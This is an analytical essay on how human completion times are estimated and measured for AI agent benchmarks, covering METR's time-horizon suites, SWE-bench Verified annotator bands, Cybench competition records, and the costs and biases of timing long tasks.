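Kwa and colleagues drew on two main kinds of evidence. The first was quality-assurance (QA) runs, in which someone does a task to check that it works and can be completed. METR had done QA runs for every task, so it always had some human time to start from, though the conditions were often looser than in a baseline. According to METR's current description of its method, a QA time can be used when a baseline time is missing.

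A QA time can be too short or too long. A tester who knows how the task was built may go straight to the solution. One who also has to report faults in the instructions will take longer than someone who only solves the task. The playtester for abstractapplic's HCAST task also earned more by reporting more hours.

The second kind of evidence was how long people had taken on similar tasks. HCAST's crossword tasks, for example, include making a 3×3 puzzle and a 5×5 one. If METR had timed only the smaller puzzle, a researcher would have to judge how much longer the larger one takes. The larger puzzle has 2.8 times as many squares, but it probably takes more than 2.8 times as long because each letter has to fit two longer words. Such comparisons are safest when people have been timed on both a shorter and a longer task than the one being estimated. For the longest task in a family, the researcher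 has to extrapolate.

According to METR's March 2026 note, a researcher then settles on an estimate, sometimes after consulting an expert. These estimates can change later. For TH1.1, METR revised the human times of 13 tasks whose definitions had not changed.

Failed attempts could also inform the estimate. Suppose a researcher expects a task to take six hours, and three baseliners then work on it for eight hours without finishing. The failures alone give only a lower bound, but the six-hour estimate helps limit how long the task could plausibly be. If the estimate has the typical error METR found (below) and people's times have a σ of 0.78, the best guess rises from six hours to about 20. It would rise less if the three people had stopped because they were stuck on something another engineer would know. A careful researcher presumably makes some adjustment like this already, but could easily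 make it too small.

### METR's check against later baselines

For some tasks, METR estimated the length first and obtained successful baselines later. In March 2026 it used these tasks to measure the error in its estimates, treating the geometric mean of each task's baselines as the true length. The errors had a standard deviation of about 1.05 on the logarithmic scale, so about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the measured length.

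For a task estimated at eight hours, this gives an 80% range of about 2 to 31 hours. Four successful baselines with the same average would give a range of about 5 to 13 hours.

With errors this large, the tasks with the longest estimates are likely to be overestimated. Of 20 tasks that would each take people four hours, about two would have estimates above 15 hours and appear among the suite's longest tasks. About two others would have estimates of an hour or less, but they would be mixed in with many tasks that really are short. METR concludes that most of its longest tasks are probably overestimated, though it still thinks several would take eight hours or more.

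The main weakness of the check is that METR could only include tasks that somebody completed. Estimates matter most for tasks that nobody completed, which are likely to be longer and less familiar. A researcher who can estimate the time needed for a one-hour data-processing script to within a factor of four may do much worse on a two-day research problem. The value of 1.05 is therefore better read as the error on METR's easier tasks.

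Successful baselines are also too short on tasks where many people fail, so an estimate that was exactly right would look too long.

The baselines are noisy as well, and some of the 1.05 may be their error. METR does not report whether it allowed for this. If it did not, the error of the estimates themselves is

σ² = 1.05² − 0.78²/n

where n is the number of successful baselines per task in the check. With one baseline per task, σ would be only 0.70. With four, it would be 0.97.

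METR reports the spread of the errors but not their average, so the check does not show whether its researchers tend to guess too high or too low. A consistent bias could do more harm than random errors, because it would shift all the estimated task lengths in the same direction.

### How well developers forecast their own work

METR's first trial of AI tools provides separate evidence on how well people predict programming time (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers forecast how long each of their issues would take, with and without AI, before they learned whether they could use it. They were predicting their own work on repositories they had worked on for an average of five years, so they were in a much better position than a METR researcher guessing how long a task would take a stranger.

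The developers forecast an average of 106 minutes for the 110 issues they did without AI. Those issues actually took about 101 minutes on average, judging by the overall average of 2.0 hours and the 34% raw difference between issues done with and without AI. The average forecast was only about 5% too high.

The forecasts were less accurate on individual issues. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59, so the forecasts accounted for about a third of the variation in actual time. Becker and colleagues had asked for issues of no more than two hours, and tasks of similar length are harder to rank, so the correlation might have been higher with a wider range of issues.

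On the 136 issues where they could use AI, the developers forecast 87 minutes on average and took about 135. They still predicted well which issues would take longer, with a correlation of 0.64. Before starting, they expected AI to save 24% of their time. Even afterwards, they thought it had saved 20%, but it had made them 19% slower.

METR needs estimates of how long tasks take without AI, but a programmer who has used AI for two years rarely sees anyone work that way. They may correctly put tasks in order from shortest to longest and still be wrong about how long each one takes.

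Like METR's check, the trial covers only finished work. The developers dropped 24 issues, 11 of them because they turned out too hard. Their forecasts for those 11 were probably too low, so including them would have made the developers look more optimistic.

### Are long tasks underestimated?

Larger pieces of work tend to take longer than planned. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen (2003) found that software projects typically overran their estimates by 30 to 40%. These were whole projects, often with several people and changing requirements, so the figure may not apply to a self-contained 20-hour task. Since forecasts for short issues were nearly unbiased, the overruns suggest that people become more optimistic as the work gets longer.

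Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compares developers' estimates with the recorded times for 1,000 tasks from open-source projects. The correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.67. If the estimates varied as much as the actual times, tasks that took ten times the typical time would have had estimates averaging only 4.7 times the typical time. Tasks estimated at ten times the typical time would likewise have taken only 4.7 times as long on average. Tasks that take a long time can therefore be underestimated on average, even if METR's view that its longest tasks are overestimates is also correct.

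Tasks that took a long time were therefore underestimated, while tasks with long estimates were overestimated. METR's longest tasks are in the second group, because METR has only estimates of their length. General optimism about long tasks would make estimates too short, but an overrun of 35% would not be enough to cancel the error in this example, where the estimates of the longest tasks are about twice as long as they should be.

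METR's researchers may also avoid extreme estimates. Someone who never estimates a task at more than 12 hours will overestimate fewer tasks, but will underestimate tasks that take several days. METR could look for this in its own check by plotting measured times against estimates. If tasks estimated at eight hours typically took five, METR could shorten similar estimates accordingly.

Estimates for short tasks do not err in a consistent direction either. The developers in the trial slightly overestimated the length of their short tasks, while contractors took far longer on the easiest SWE-bench Verified tasks than its annotators had estimated.

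### Asking a language model for the time

A model can estimate the length of thousands of tasks at very little cost. Anthropic had Claude do this for 100,000 conversations to estimate how much time people save by using it. Claude reads each conversation and estimates how many hours a competent professional would need to do the same work, assuming they have the necessary skills and all relevant context. It writes two to five sentences of reasoning before giving a number.

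Anthropic first tested whether small changes to the prompt's wording changed Claude's estimates. On 1,800 conversations, the estimates from different versions of the prompt had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. This shows that Claude's estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate.

The 1,000 open-source tasks provided a stricter test, because developers had recorded how long they took:

| Estimator | Correlation of logarithms | Rank correlation |
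|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten timed examples | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Anthropic's description of Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' is fair for the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the tasks. But on the logarithmic scale, the one that matters for time horizons, the developers' estimates accounted for about 45% of the variation and Claude's for about 21%. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and its estimates were too high overall.

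In this comparison, Claude saw only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar work took. The prompt also told Claude to answer with a number and no explanation, unlike the prompt for the conversations. The test therefore provides little evidence of how accurate Claude is when it can read a full transcript and reason about it.

The ten examples in the last row are *anchors*, tasks with known human times that the model can use for comparison. Including them barely changed one correlation and lowered the other. But anchors mainly help set the overall scale of the estimates, which a correlation does not measure. If Claude's estimates were all twice as long as they should be, halving them would leave both correlations the same.

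*Think Fast* (June 2026) anchors model-made estimates to a larger set of human data, with 733 attempts (495 successful) across 12 benchmark families. A set this large can cover many types and lengths of task, so the model has to extrapolate less. However, any error in the human times carries over into the estimates. For example, if the anchors include only successful attempts, the model will underestimate the length of hard tasks.

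METR (2026) tried a model judge on 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-4o summarised what the agent had done and kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would have taken to produce the successful output. GPT-5 was instructed to count no time for failed or abandoned work, or for setting up the agent. The prompt included worked examples of what to count, but none with a known human time.

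METR compared the judge with 34 human estimates, most of them by staff looking at their own transcripts. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and usually higher. The correlation between the logarithms was 0.83. METR notes that this is higher than the 0.67 for developers in Anthropic's test, but that test compared estimates with recorded times rather than with other people's estimates. If the judge's estimates contain no information about a task's real length beyond what people would guess, their correlation with real times would be about 0.83 × 0.67, or 0.56.

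METR also asked several staff how much faster Claude Code had made them, and all gave lower figures than the judge's estimates implied. If the staff overestimated the benefit of AI, as the developers in the trial did, the judge's times were even less accurate than this comparison suggests.

Neither prompt would give suitable times for METR's suite, because both specify a person with full context, while METR's baseliners see the code for the first time. On METR's own issues, this difference in context changed the time taken by a factor of 5 to 18, more than any of the errors discussed here. A prompt for the suite would have to describe a contractor who is new to the code, and its anchors would have to come from such contractors.

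### When a model rates tasks for other models

Evaluators use human time because it does not depend on how AI systems perform. A model's estimate of that time may not be independent in this way, because it may partly reflect how hard the task is for the model, and other models are likely to have difficulty with the same things.

Suppose two tasks each take people two hours, but models find one easy and the other difficult. A model might rate the easy one at one hour and the difficult one at four. Agents then pass the easy one and fail the difficult one. Under the human times, agents complete half of the two-hour tasks, while under the model's ratings they succeed at one hour and fail at four. The 50% horizon is about two hours in both cases, but the fitted curve is much steeper with the model's ratings, so the agents look more reliable on short tasks and the 80% horizon is too long.

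The ratings would also make human time look like a better predictor of AI performance than it is. Evaluators could no longer use the fit of the curve as evidence that the method works, because the model might have produced the fit.

METR's transcript study is particularly vulnerable to this, because GPT-5 is given an agent's work on the task before it estimates the human time. That does not matter much for a rough measure of time saved, but it would for a benchmark. It would be safer to have the model estimate each task's length from the instructions and a reference solution before any agent attempts it. Evaluators could then keep the estimates fixed, so that a newer model whose estimates differ does not change the scale. They would also need timed tasks that the model has not seen, including long ones, to measure its error.

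Human estimators can also be biased. A METR researcher who has watched several agents fail at a task may give a longer estimate of how long it takes people. METR wrote its SWAA tasks before seeing how models did on them, to guard against a related problem.

### When an estimate beats a baseline

Taken at face value, METR's figures favour even a single successful baseline over an estimate. The next table also shows the result of combining the two, with each weighted by its precision (one over the square of its σ):

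| Available evidence | Error (σ) | 80% range, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 1.05 | 3.8 |
| One baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| One baseline and an estimate | 0.63 | 2.2 |
| Two baselines | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Two baselines and an estimate | 0.49 | 1.9 |

An estimate contains about as much information as half a baseline. METR drops the estimate once it has a valid baseline, which makes little difference if four people have succeeded but discards useful evidence if only one has. If the estimate was eight hours and one person finished in three, combining the two would give about 4 hours 15 minutes.

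The ranking of the first two rows is uncertain. If METR did not remove the noise in the baselines from its 1.05, and most of the tasks in its check had only one success, the estimates have a σ of about 0.70, which makes them slightly more accurate than a single baseline but still less accurate than two.

A baseline can also be less accurate than the table implies because the people who succeed can be faster than is typical. In the earlier example of a strict eight-hour limit, a 16-hour task appeared to take 5.2 hours, and timing more people would not correct this. The error is 1.12 on the logarithmic scale, so an unbiased estimate with a σ of 1.05 would be a little more accurate than any number of such baselines. Baselines are still more accurate for a task that typically takes eight hours, but estimates become more accurate above about 14 hours, provided that METR's researchers estimate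 long tasks as well as short ones.

Estimates are also cheaper than timed attempts for long tasks. If half of the attempts at an eight-hour task succeed, METR may have to pay for 16 hours of work to get one usable time, which costs $800 to $1,600 at HCAST's base rates, before bonuses. An expert could read the task and estimate its length in a small fraction of that time, and METR could ask several experts independently. The average of their estimates would be more accurate than a single estimate, but each added expert would help less than if their errors were unrelated, because they would all read the same instructions and could miss the same difficulty.

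Baselines of 26 tasks by many different people would contain separate errors that partly cancel out. If a few researchers instead estimated all 26 and shared a habit of guessing high or low, their errors would add up. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that such a habit could distort the measured acceleration of AI progress in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no baselines.

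## Timing tasks that take days or weeks

METR paid baseliners for at most eight hours per task. A 40-hour task takes a week of full-time work, and a 160-hour task takes a month. METR could time people on tasks this long, but each attempt would cost more and be more likely to fail, and fewer qualified people would be available.

### The cost of four successful baselines

Evaluators who want k successful baselines of a T-hour task should expect to pay for about kT/p hours of work, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

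If half of attempts succeed, getting four successes on a 40-hour task takes eight attempts and 320 hours. At the $100 an hour METR once advertised, wages come to $32,000. Under the same terms, the four success bonuses and the speed bonus add $12,000, bringing the total to $44,000.

A 50% success rate may be optimistic. METR's fitted curve for its baseliners puts their chance of success on 40-hour tasks at about 15%.

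| Share of attempts that succeed | Expected attempts | Hours of work | Cost with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.3 | 213 | $33,300 |
| 50% | 8 | 320 | $44,000 |
| 25% | 16 | 640 | $76,000 |
| 15% | 26.7 | 1,067 | $118,700 |

The estimate in the last row is probably too high, since people who quit after a few hours cost much less than people who struggle for a week. But a benchmark needs many tasks, and twenty at a 50% success rate would cost $880,000 and take 6,400 hours. All the baselines in the 2025 paper took 2,529 hours.

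The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) estimates in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that a baseline for one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, based on METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour. That assumes a single, successful attempt. Four successes at a 50% success rate would take 1,280 hours and cost $64,000 at the same hourly pay, before bonuses.

### Who can spare a month

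Lee doubts that METR could find experienced programmers for tasks of several weeks, because many would have to quit their day jobs. That would leave freelancers, people between contracts, and people willing to work in the evenings. It's hard to say whether this group would be faster or slower than METR's existing baseliners, but it would be made up of different people, and they would be timed only on the long tasks.

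Someone working ten hours a week would need 16 weeks, or 112 days, for a 160-hour task. According to TH1.1, the horizon of the best models doubled in not much longer than that, 131 days. The agents that METR wanted to test when the baseliner started would be out of date by the time the baseliner finished.

The ban on AI tools also becomes harder to accept, because a 40-hour baseline asks for a full week without them.

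Some people who start will leave for reasons unrelated to the task, such as illness or a better offer. If 5% of them leave on each eight-hour working day, 77% will remain after 40 hours of work and 36% after 160. These departures raise the cost and bias the result toward shorter times. A fast programmer who needs 20 hours has an 88% chance of staying to the end, while a slow one who needs 80 has a 60% chance. The fast programmer is about one and a half times as likely to appear in the data, even if both are equally able to finish.

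Interruptions increase the recorded time, because baseliners need time to remember where they were. If that takes 20 minutes per session, someone who does a 40-hour task in five eight-hour days spends 1 hour 40 minutes catching up. Someone who does it in twenty two-hour evenings spends 6 hours 40 minutes catching up, a sixth of the task's nominal length. For tasks this long, evaluators would need to control people's schedules or at least record them.

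### Where the 2026 suite ran out

The hardest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours, according to Lee. One of them is to write a control algorithm that makes a four-wheeled robot follow a curved path quickly even when its wheels slip.

Few tasks were close to that length. In March 2026 Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. (METR's count of 31 also included tasks of exactly eight hours.) Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. It never solved the other five, but a fitted curve needs failures on long tasks to show where an agent's ability ends, and five is a small number.

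This made the result very sensitive to the choice of tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the model's measured horizon from about 14.5 hours to roughly 8 or 20. Cotra's figure for the same model was 12 hours, probably because METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in early March.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. The logistic formula shows why a limit around there makes sense. With the β of 0.86 from earlier examples, an agent with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on 37% of 30-hour tasks, and an agent with a 60-hour horizon on 64%. If the suite had ten such tasks, the two agents should pass about four and six of them on average. A difference of two tasks could easily be luck, even though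 one agent's horizon is almost four times the other's.

The lengths of most of these long tasks were also estimates. METR expects errors in task lengths to raise the 50% horizons of the most capable models, so measurements near the limit were probably too high as well as imprecise.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

TH2 supplied the harder tasks METR needed to measure newer models. In an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining, Kinniment and colleagues describe how they set the difficulty of these tasks. METR relies on estimates for the tasks that extend the scale.

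METR's earlier estimates were usually within a factor of four of the measured time. If the error were the same for longer tasks, a task estimated at 100 hours would have an 80% range of about 26 to 384 hours. The error may well be larger, because researchers estimating a 100-hour task have no timed task of similar length to compare it with.

Adding long tasks is useful even when their lengths are only rough estimates. The tasks are hard enough that the strongest agents fail some of them, so evaluators can again tell which of two agents is better. Converting the results into hours is uncertain, because an agent that passes half of the tasks estimated at 100 hours has a horizon of about 100 hours only if the estimates are right on average.

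For some of the new tasks, the quality of the work matters more than how long it takes a person. In one that Newsroom America describes, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A person might spend a day or a month designing an evaluation, and the month-long version could still be useless. A length in hours would leave out most of what makes such a task hard. Comparing the work with what people produce, as METR did with the philosophical arguments, is more informative.

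### Cheaper ways to measure long tasks

Evaluators have several alternatives to timing whole tasks. The next table gives rough costs for a 40-hour task at $100 an hour, excluding bonuses and the cost of building the task. The number of people and the preparation times are illustrative.

| Method | Work to pay for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time the whole task | Four successes at a 50% success rate: 320 hours | $32,000 |
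| Time five eight-hour parts | One success per part at 50%, plus 40 hours of preparation: 120 hours | $12,000 |
| Score people after eight hours | Eight people: 64 hours | $6,400 |
| Use records of a past project | One day to reconstruct the hours | $800 |
| Rank tasks by judged difficulty | 435 five-minute comparisons for 30 tasks: 36 hours | $120 per task |

**Timing the parts.** Splitting a task saves money partly because a failure wastes eight hours instead of 40. It also makes better use of people. If a different person does each of the five parts, fast and slow times partly cancel out. With METR's σ of 0.78 for each part and independent errors, the total has an error of about 0.39 on the logarithmic scale, the same as the average of four people who each do the whole task. (The total estimates the ordinary mean, so evaluators would have to divide it by about 1.36 to make it comparable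 with METR's geometric means.)

However, the times for the parts may not add up to the time for the whole task. Each person has to get to know the code, which makes the total too long. If that takes 80 minutes, as METR's experiment with its own pull requests suggested, five people spend 400 minutes on it where one person would spend 80. But whoever does the fourth part starts from a correct version of the first three, and never has to deal with a bad design decision made on the first day. This makes the total too short, possibly by much more.

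Some tasks can hardly be split. Cotra gives the example of a simple browser game that takes one person a day. A programmer working on the user input finds that the main game loop has to change too, so it is hard to hand over one piece cleanly. METR describes its typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. Evaluators can't time work on a later bug separately without giving away the earlier ones.

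An evaluator could test the method by timing a few tasks both whole and in parts. If the parts of an eight-hour task add up to eight hours, that gives some support for using the method on a 40-hour task, though mistakes have more time to accumulate on the longer one.

**Scoring after a fixed time** keeps the cost predictable, because everyone stops at the same point. METR did this for RE-Bench, and its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how to convert scores back into time. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a model-training script run faster, with help from one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

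Evaluators could use the same comparison for people and agents by finding how long unaided people need to reach an agent's score. They could not use the pilot's hours for this because all the participants had AI. If an agent scores higher than anyone manages within the eight-hour limit, the evaluators learn only that people would need more than eight hours. Extrapolating from people's scores may be unreliable because progress on a long project is often uneven. For example, a team that spends its first day on design may have nothing to score that evening and still finish first.

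**Using past projects.** Companies and open-source projects have already completed many long tasks, so no one has to be paid to do them again. But it is hard to find out how many hours each task took. The history of a codebase shows when programmers saved their changes, not how long they worked, so two changes made a week apart could represent 2 hours of work or 40. Timesheets are better, but they often combine several tasks, and the people who filled them in usually knew the code well, so their hours are not comparable with a newcomer's.

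Past projects also changed while people were working on them. A customer asks for something else in the third week, and the team throws away some of its earlier work. An agent that receives the final specification on the first day has an easier task than the original team had. If the project was public, the finished code may also be in the model's training data. Records are therefore most useful for checking whether an estimate is plausible. If a company recorded 300 hours for a project and a researcher estimates 40 for a similar one, someone should investigate the difference.

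**Ranking by difficulty.** Experts can judge which of two tasks would take longer without estimating either time. These judgements take little effort, but they only put the tasks in order. To convert the order into hours, evaluators need known times for some tasks spread along the list. A ranking can show that a task would take longer than every timed task, but not whether it would take 50 hours or 500.

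*BRIDGE* (2026) describes a statistical version that uses the results of AI models instead of experts' opinions. It starts from a standard formula in item response theory:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. As in the horizon formula, σ is the logistic function. The method estimates these values from the results of many models on several benchmarks. On tasks with known human times, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time, which makes it possible to infer human times for tasks that nobody has timed. With this method, the estimated 50% horizon doubles about every six months.

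This approach is attractive for a new benchmark of one-hour tasks, where some models succeed and others fail. It is much weaker for the tasks METR most needs to measure. If no model solves a task, researchers can tell that b is high but not how high. Even if some models solve it, researchers have to extend the line well beyond the tasks people have completed. The inferred times are also no longer independent of AI performance.

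Of these methods, timing the parts separately seems the most promising for tasks of about a week, if they have natural stages. It measures the hours people actually work, and evaluators can check the total against a few whole attempts. For month-long projects, evaluators first have to decide which human time to measure.

### Projects that people share

Cotra doubts that the time horizon remains meaningful once it reaches several weeks of work. She starts by arguing that longer tasks are easier to divide among people. A one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide, because each step depends on the result of the last. People can divide an eight-hour task with some difficulty. Dividing a month-long task often helps, and a company would nearly always give a project of several person-years to a team.

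Very few tasks therefore seem to her inherently year-long. A mathematician's year of work on one conjecture may be an exception. Most large software projects look more like collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If that were completely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on a project of any size. Some would manage and divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and good records would make up for the fact that no single agent understood the whole project.

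Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a project benefit from an understanding of its purpose that nobody writes down in a task tracker. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that people without this understanding could complete it might take two months. But she thinks it might work surprisingly well for a large class of software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more documentation and planning than human teams do. She says it is not clear how far this will go.

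For this reason, her colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed a different measure, the calendar time that a large team would need. An online shop might take one programmer 160 hours, with 16 hours for design, 16 hours for each of eight separate parts, such as the checkout and the inventory page, and then 16 hours to put everything together. Eight programmers could build the parts at the same time and finish the shop in 48 working hours, if they lost no time to coordination. But if fixing a fault in a complex system would also take one programmer 160 hours, and every step depends on the one before, a team would still need about 160 hours.

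The two tasks are equally long by solo time, but the second is more than three times as long by team time. Team time also gives a sensible length for METR's example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which a thousand people could finish in an hour.

The two measures would show different rates of progress. Suppose an agent's solo horizon rose from 8 to 160 hours, a twentyfold increase. If none of the 8-hour tasks could be divided and all the 160-hour tasks could be divided like the online shop, its team horizon would rise sixfold, from 8 to 48 hours. Some of the apparent growth in long horizons might therefore come from tasks that are larger but not much harder.

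### The case for solo hours

Team time would be even more expensive to measure. Paying eight programmers for 48 hours each costs $38,400 at $100 an hour, compared with $16,000 for one programmer working 160 hours, and it produces only one baseline. The result would depend on how well the team members knew each other and how well someone had planned the work. "A large team" is also vague. Eighty people would take a different amount of time from eight, and might be slower if they spent much of their time in meetings. In practice, evaluators would have to estimate team time from a plan of how the parts of the task depend on each other, which would add a second judgement to the solo estimate.

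Solo hours also have a clearer economic meaning. A company that pays for 160 hours of work wants to know whether an agent can do that work, and may not care whether the agent does it as one long task or ten short ones. If an agent completes the online shop by running eight copies of itself, its long horizon is valid for this purpose but misleading for someone who wants to know how long an agent can pursue a single line of work without losing track.

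METR avoids part of the problem by aiming for tasks that are coherent units of work and can't be trivially split into independent pieces. For tasks that can't be split at all, solo time and team time are the same, and solo time is much easier to measure. This is a good reason to keep using solo hours for tasks of up to a few days.

The rule is less helpful for longer projects. The online shop can be split, but not trivially, because someone has to spend 16 hours on the design first. If METR excluded every project like it, the remaining month-long tasks would be unusual. METR notes that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most tasks that take people months require collaboration. It also says it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean.

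A solo time may not exist for some of these projects. If a product needs a designer, a security specialist and a machine-learning engineer, any one of them would have to learn two new professions to build it alone. The specialists' combined hours are easier to find and closer to what an employer would pay for, but they include meetings and handovers that someone working alone would not need. Evaluators should at least state which time they are estimating.

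Researchers could also record how each long task can be split among people, since whoever estimates its length has to think through the steps anyway. With enough tasks, they could check whether agents do better on tasks that can be split than on tasks that can't but take one person just as long. If so, the time a team needs would predict an agent's success better than the time one person needs.

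## Human times in other agent and coding benchmarks

METR paid several people to complete each HCAST task and timed them, but few other benchmarks measure human times this way. Most take them from annotators' judgements, competition records, workers' own reports or short demonstrations. These times cover different kinds of work by different people, so a task listed as two hours in one benchmark may be listed as 20 minutes in another.

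| Benchmark | Source of the human time | People | Assumed familiarity | Failures | Typical lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST (software tasks) | Timed attempts | Contractors | New to the code | Left out | 1 minute to 30 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | Annotators' time bands | Python developers | A few hours with the codebase | Annotators assume success | 91% under an hour |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Competition records | Fastest team | New to the challenge | Left out | Median about 50 minutes |
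| GDPval (office work) | Workers' own reports | Experienced professionals | Their own work | None, because the work was finished | Median 5 hours |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | Workers' own reports | Freelancers | Their own project | None, because the work was finished | Median 11.5 hours |
| OSWorld (using desktop software) | Short timed runs | Students | New to the task | Success rate reported | About 2 minutes |
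| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Authors' estimates | Nobody timed | Varies by author | Authors assume success | Minutes to days |
| PaperBench (replicating research) | Long runs, scored as they go | People with or studying for PhDs | New to the paper's code | Partial credit | Up to 48 hours |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance coding) | Price only | Nobody timed | Not specified | Not applicable | No times |

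### Annotators' time bands

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue and the code, and succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the quality check that produced the time ratings. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 issues for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and to estimate how long each issue would take to fix.

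Under OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, annotators had to imagine an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. They estimated how long this engineer would need to understand the problem, find a solution and write the code. If the issue was too vague to solve, they could assume that someone had clarified what was wanted.

They chose from four bands. The average numbers of changed lines in the next table come from Brand and Denain (2025), *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* The last column shows the lengths that Kwa and colleagues assigned when they calculated time horizons on the benchmark.

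| Band | OpenAI's example | Issues | Lines changed | Assigned length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Adding some assertions to a function | 196 (39%) | 5 | 3.9 min |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs some thought | 259 (52%) | 14 | 30 min |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function, or editing several files | 42 (8%) | 50 | 2 h |
| Over 4 hours | An esoteric issue that needs research and over 100 changed lines | 3 (under 1%) | – | 8 h |

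Three developers rated each issue separately. When they disagreed about its quality, OpenAI used the most severe rating, so one objection was enough to exclude an issue. The announcement doesn't include a rule for combining the time ratings, which could greatly affect the estimates. If two developers choose the shortest band and the third chooses one to four hours, the issue's estimated length is 3.9 minutes using the median rating and two hours using the highest.

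Annotators also knew the answer before they estimated the time, because the instructions told them to first open the original pull request and study the code that had fixed the issue. A five-line fix looks quick to someone reading it, even if the programmer who wrote it spent an hour working out which five lines to change. Brand and Denain point out that the time ratings agree well with the amount of code changed. The ratings may be sound, but we would see the same agreement if annotators had judged the time from the length of the fix.

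Kwa and colleagues checked the ratings by timing people on six of the issues. The four in the shortest band took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Only one of these times fell within the band, and their geometric mean was 33 minutes, more than eight times the assigned length. The other two issues, in the one-to-four-hour band, each took between two and three hours, as predicted.

Brand and Denain caution that six issues are about 1% of the benchmark, and that METR did not specify how well its engineers knew the projects. But Kwa and colleagues describe the engineers as lacking context, so they had not had the few hours of familiarity that the annotators were told to assume. The annotators' estimates may therefore have been roughly right for the engineer they were asked to imagine, but far too low for a newcomer. Timing a few people after they had spent an afternoon with the code would show whether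 the gap comes from poor estimates or from unfamiliarity with the code.

Part of the discrepancy also comes from converting bands into single numbers. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of each band's limits, but the shortest band has no lower limit. Their figure of 3.9 minutes implies that they used one minute. A lower limit of five minutes would have given 8.7 minutes, more than doubling the estimated length of the tasks in that band, which make up two-fifths of the benchmark. The longest band has no upper limit either, but it contains only three issues. When Kwa and colleagues measured AI progress with their estimated lengths, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, which they attribute partly to underestimating the easy tasks.

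The quality check also removed most of the long issues. Annotators rated about 377 of the 1,699 issues (22%) at over an hour. OpenAI included as many of these as it could, but the final benchmark has only 45. About 12% of the long issues passed the check, compared with about 34% of the shorter ones. The long issues that remain are unusually well specified, and are probably easier than other work that takes a programmer two hours.

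OpenAI no longer recommends SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark has become increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have been trained on its problems. Human time is a poor guide to how difficult a problem is for a model that has memorized the solution.

### Competition records

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a secret string called a flag. It rates each task by its *first solve time*, the time until the first team found the flag. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

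Competition records are useful because the teams were trying to win, nobody had to pay them, and many attempted the same challenges. But the first solve time is the fastest team's, so it understates how long a typical team takes, and it depends on how many teams took part. Suppose a challenge typically takes a team two hours, and teams vary as much as METR's baseliners do (σ = 0.78). The fastest of eight teams would then need about 40 minutes, the fastest of 100 about 17, and the fastest of 831 about 10.

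Those team counts are realistic. Glacier, one of the competitions, had 831 teams, though not all of them would have tried every challenge. The largest, run by the company Hack The Box, had 4,493. Its website didn't list first solve times, so Zhang and colleagues used the fastest time among the eight teams that had solved every challenge. This left out any team that was quicker on one challenge but failed another. Two challenges with the same first solve time may therefore differ in difficulty if they come from different competitions.

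The recorded times can also be too long. METR stops the clock when a baseliner takes a break, but a competition clock runs from the moment a challenge is released, so it may include time a team spends on other challenges or sleeping. The longest time in Cybench, just under 25 hours, probably includes both. The recorded time can also understate the work, because when several people on a team work on one challenge, an hour on the clock is several hours of work.

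For two challenges from the Hong Kong competition HKCert, Zhang and colleagues had to work out the solve times from chat messages. The organisers announced that four teams had solved one of them, MOTP, 4 hours and 52 minutes after the start. A second set of challenges had come out after four hours. Because MOTP was labelled easy, Zhang and colleagues assumed it belonged to the second set and recorded 52 minutes. If it was in the first set, the true time could be more than five times as long.

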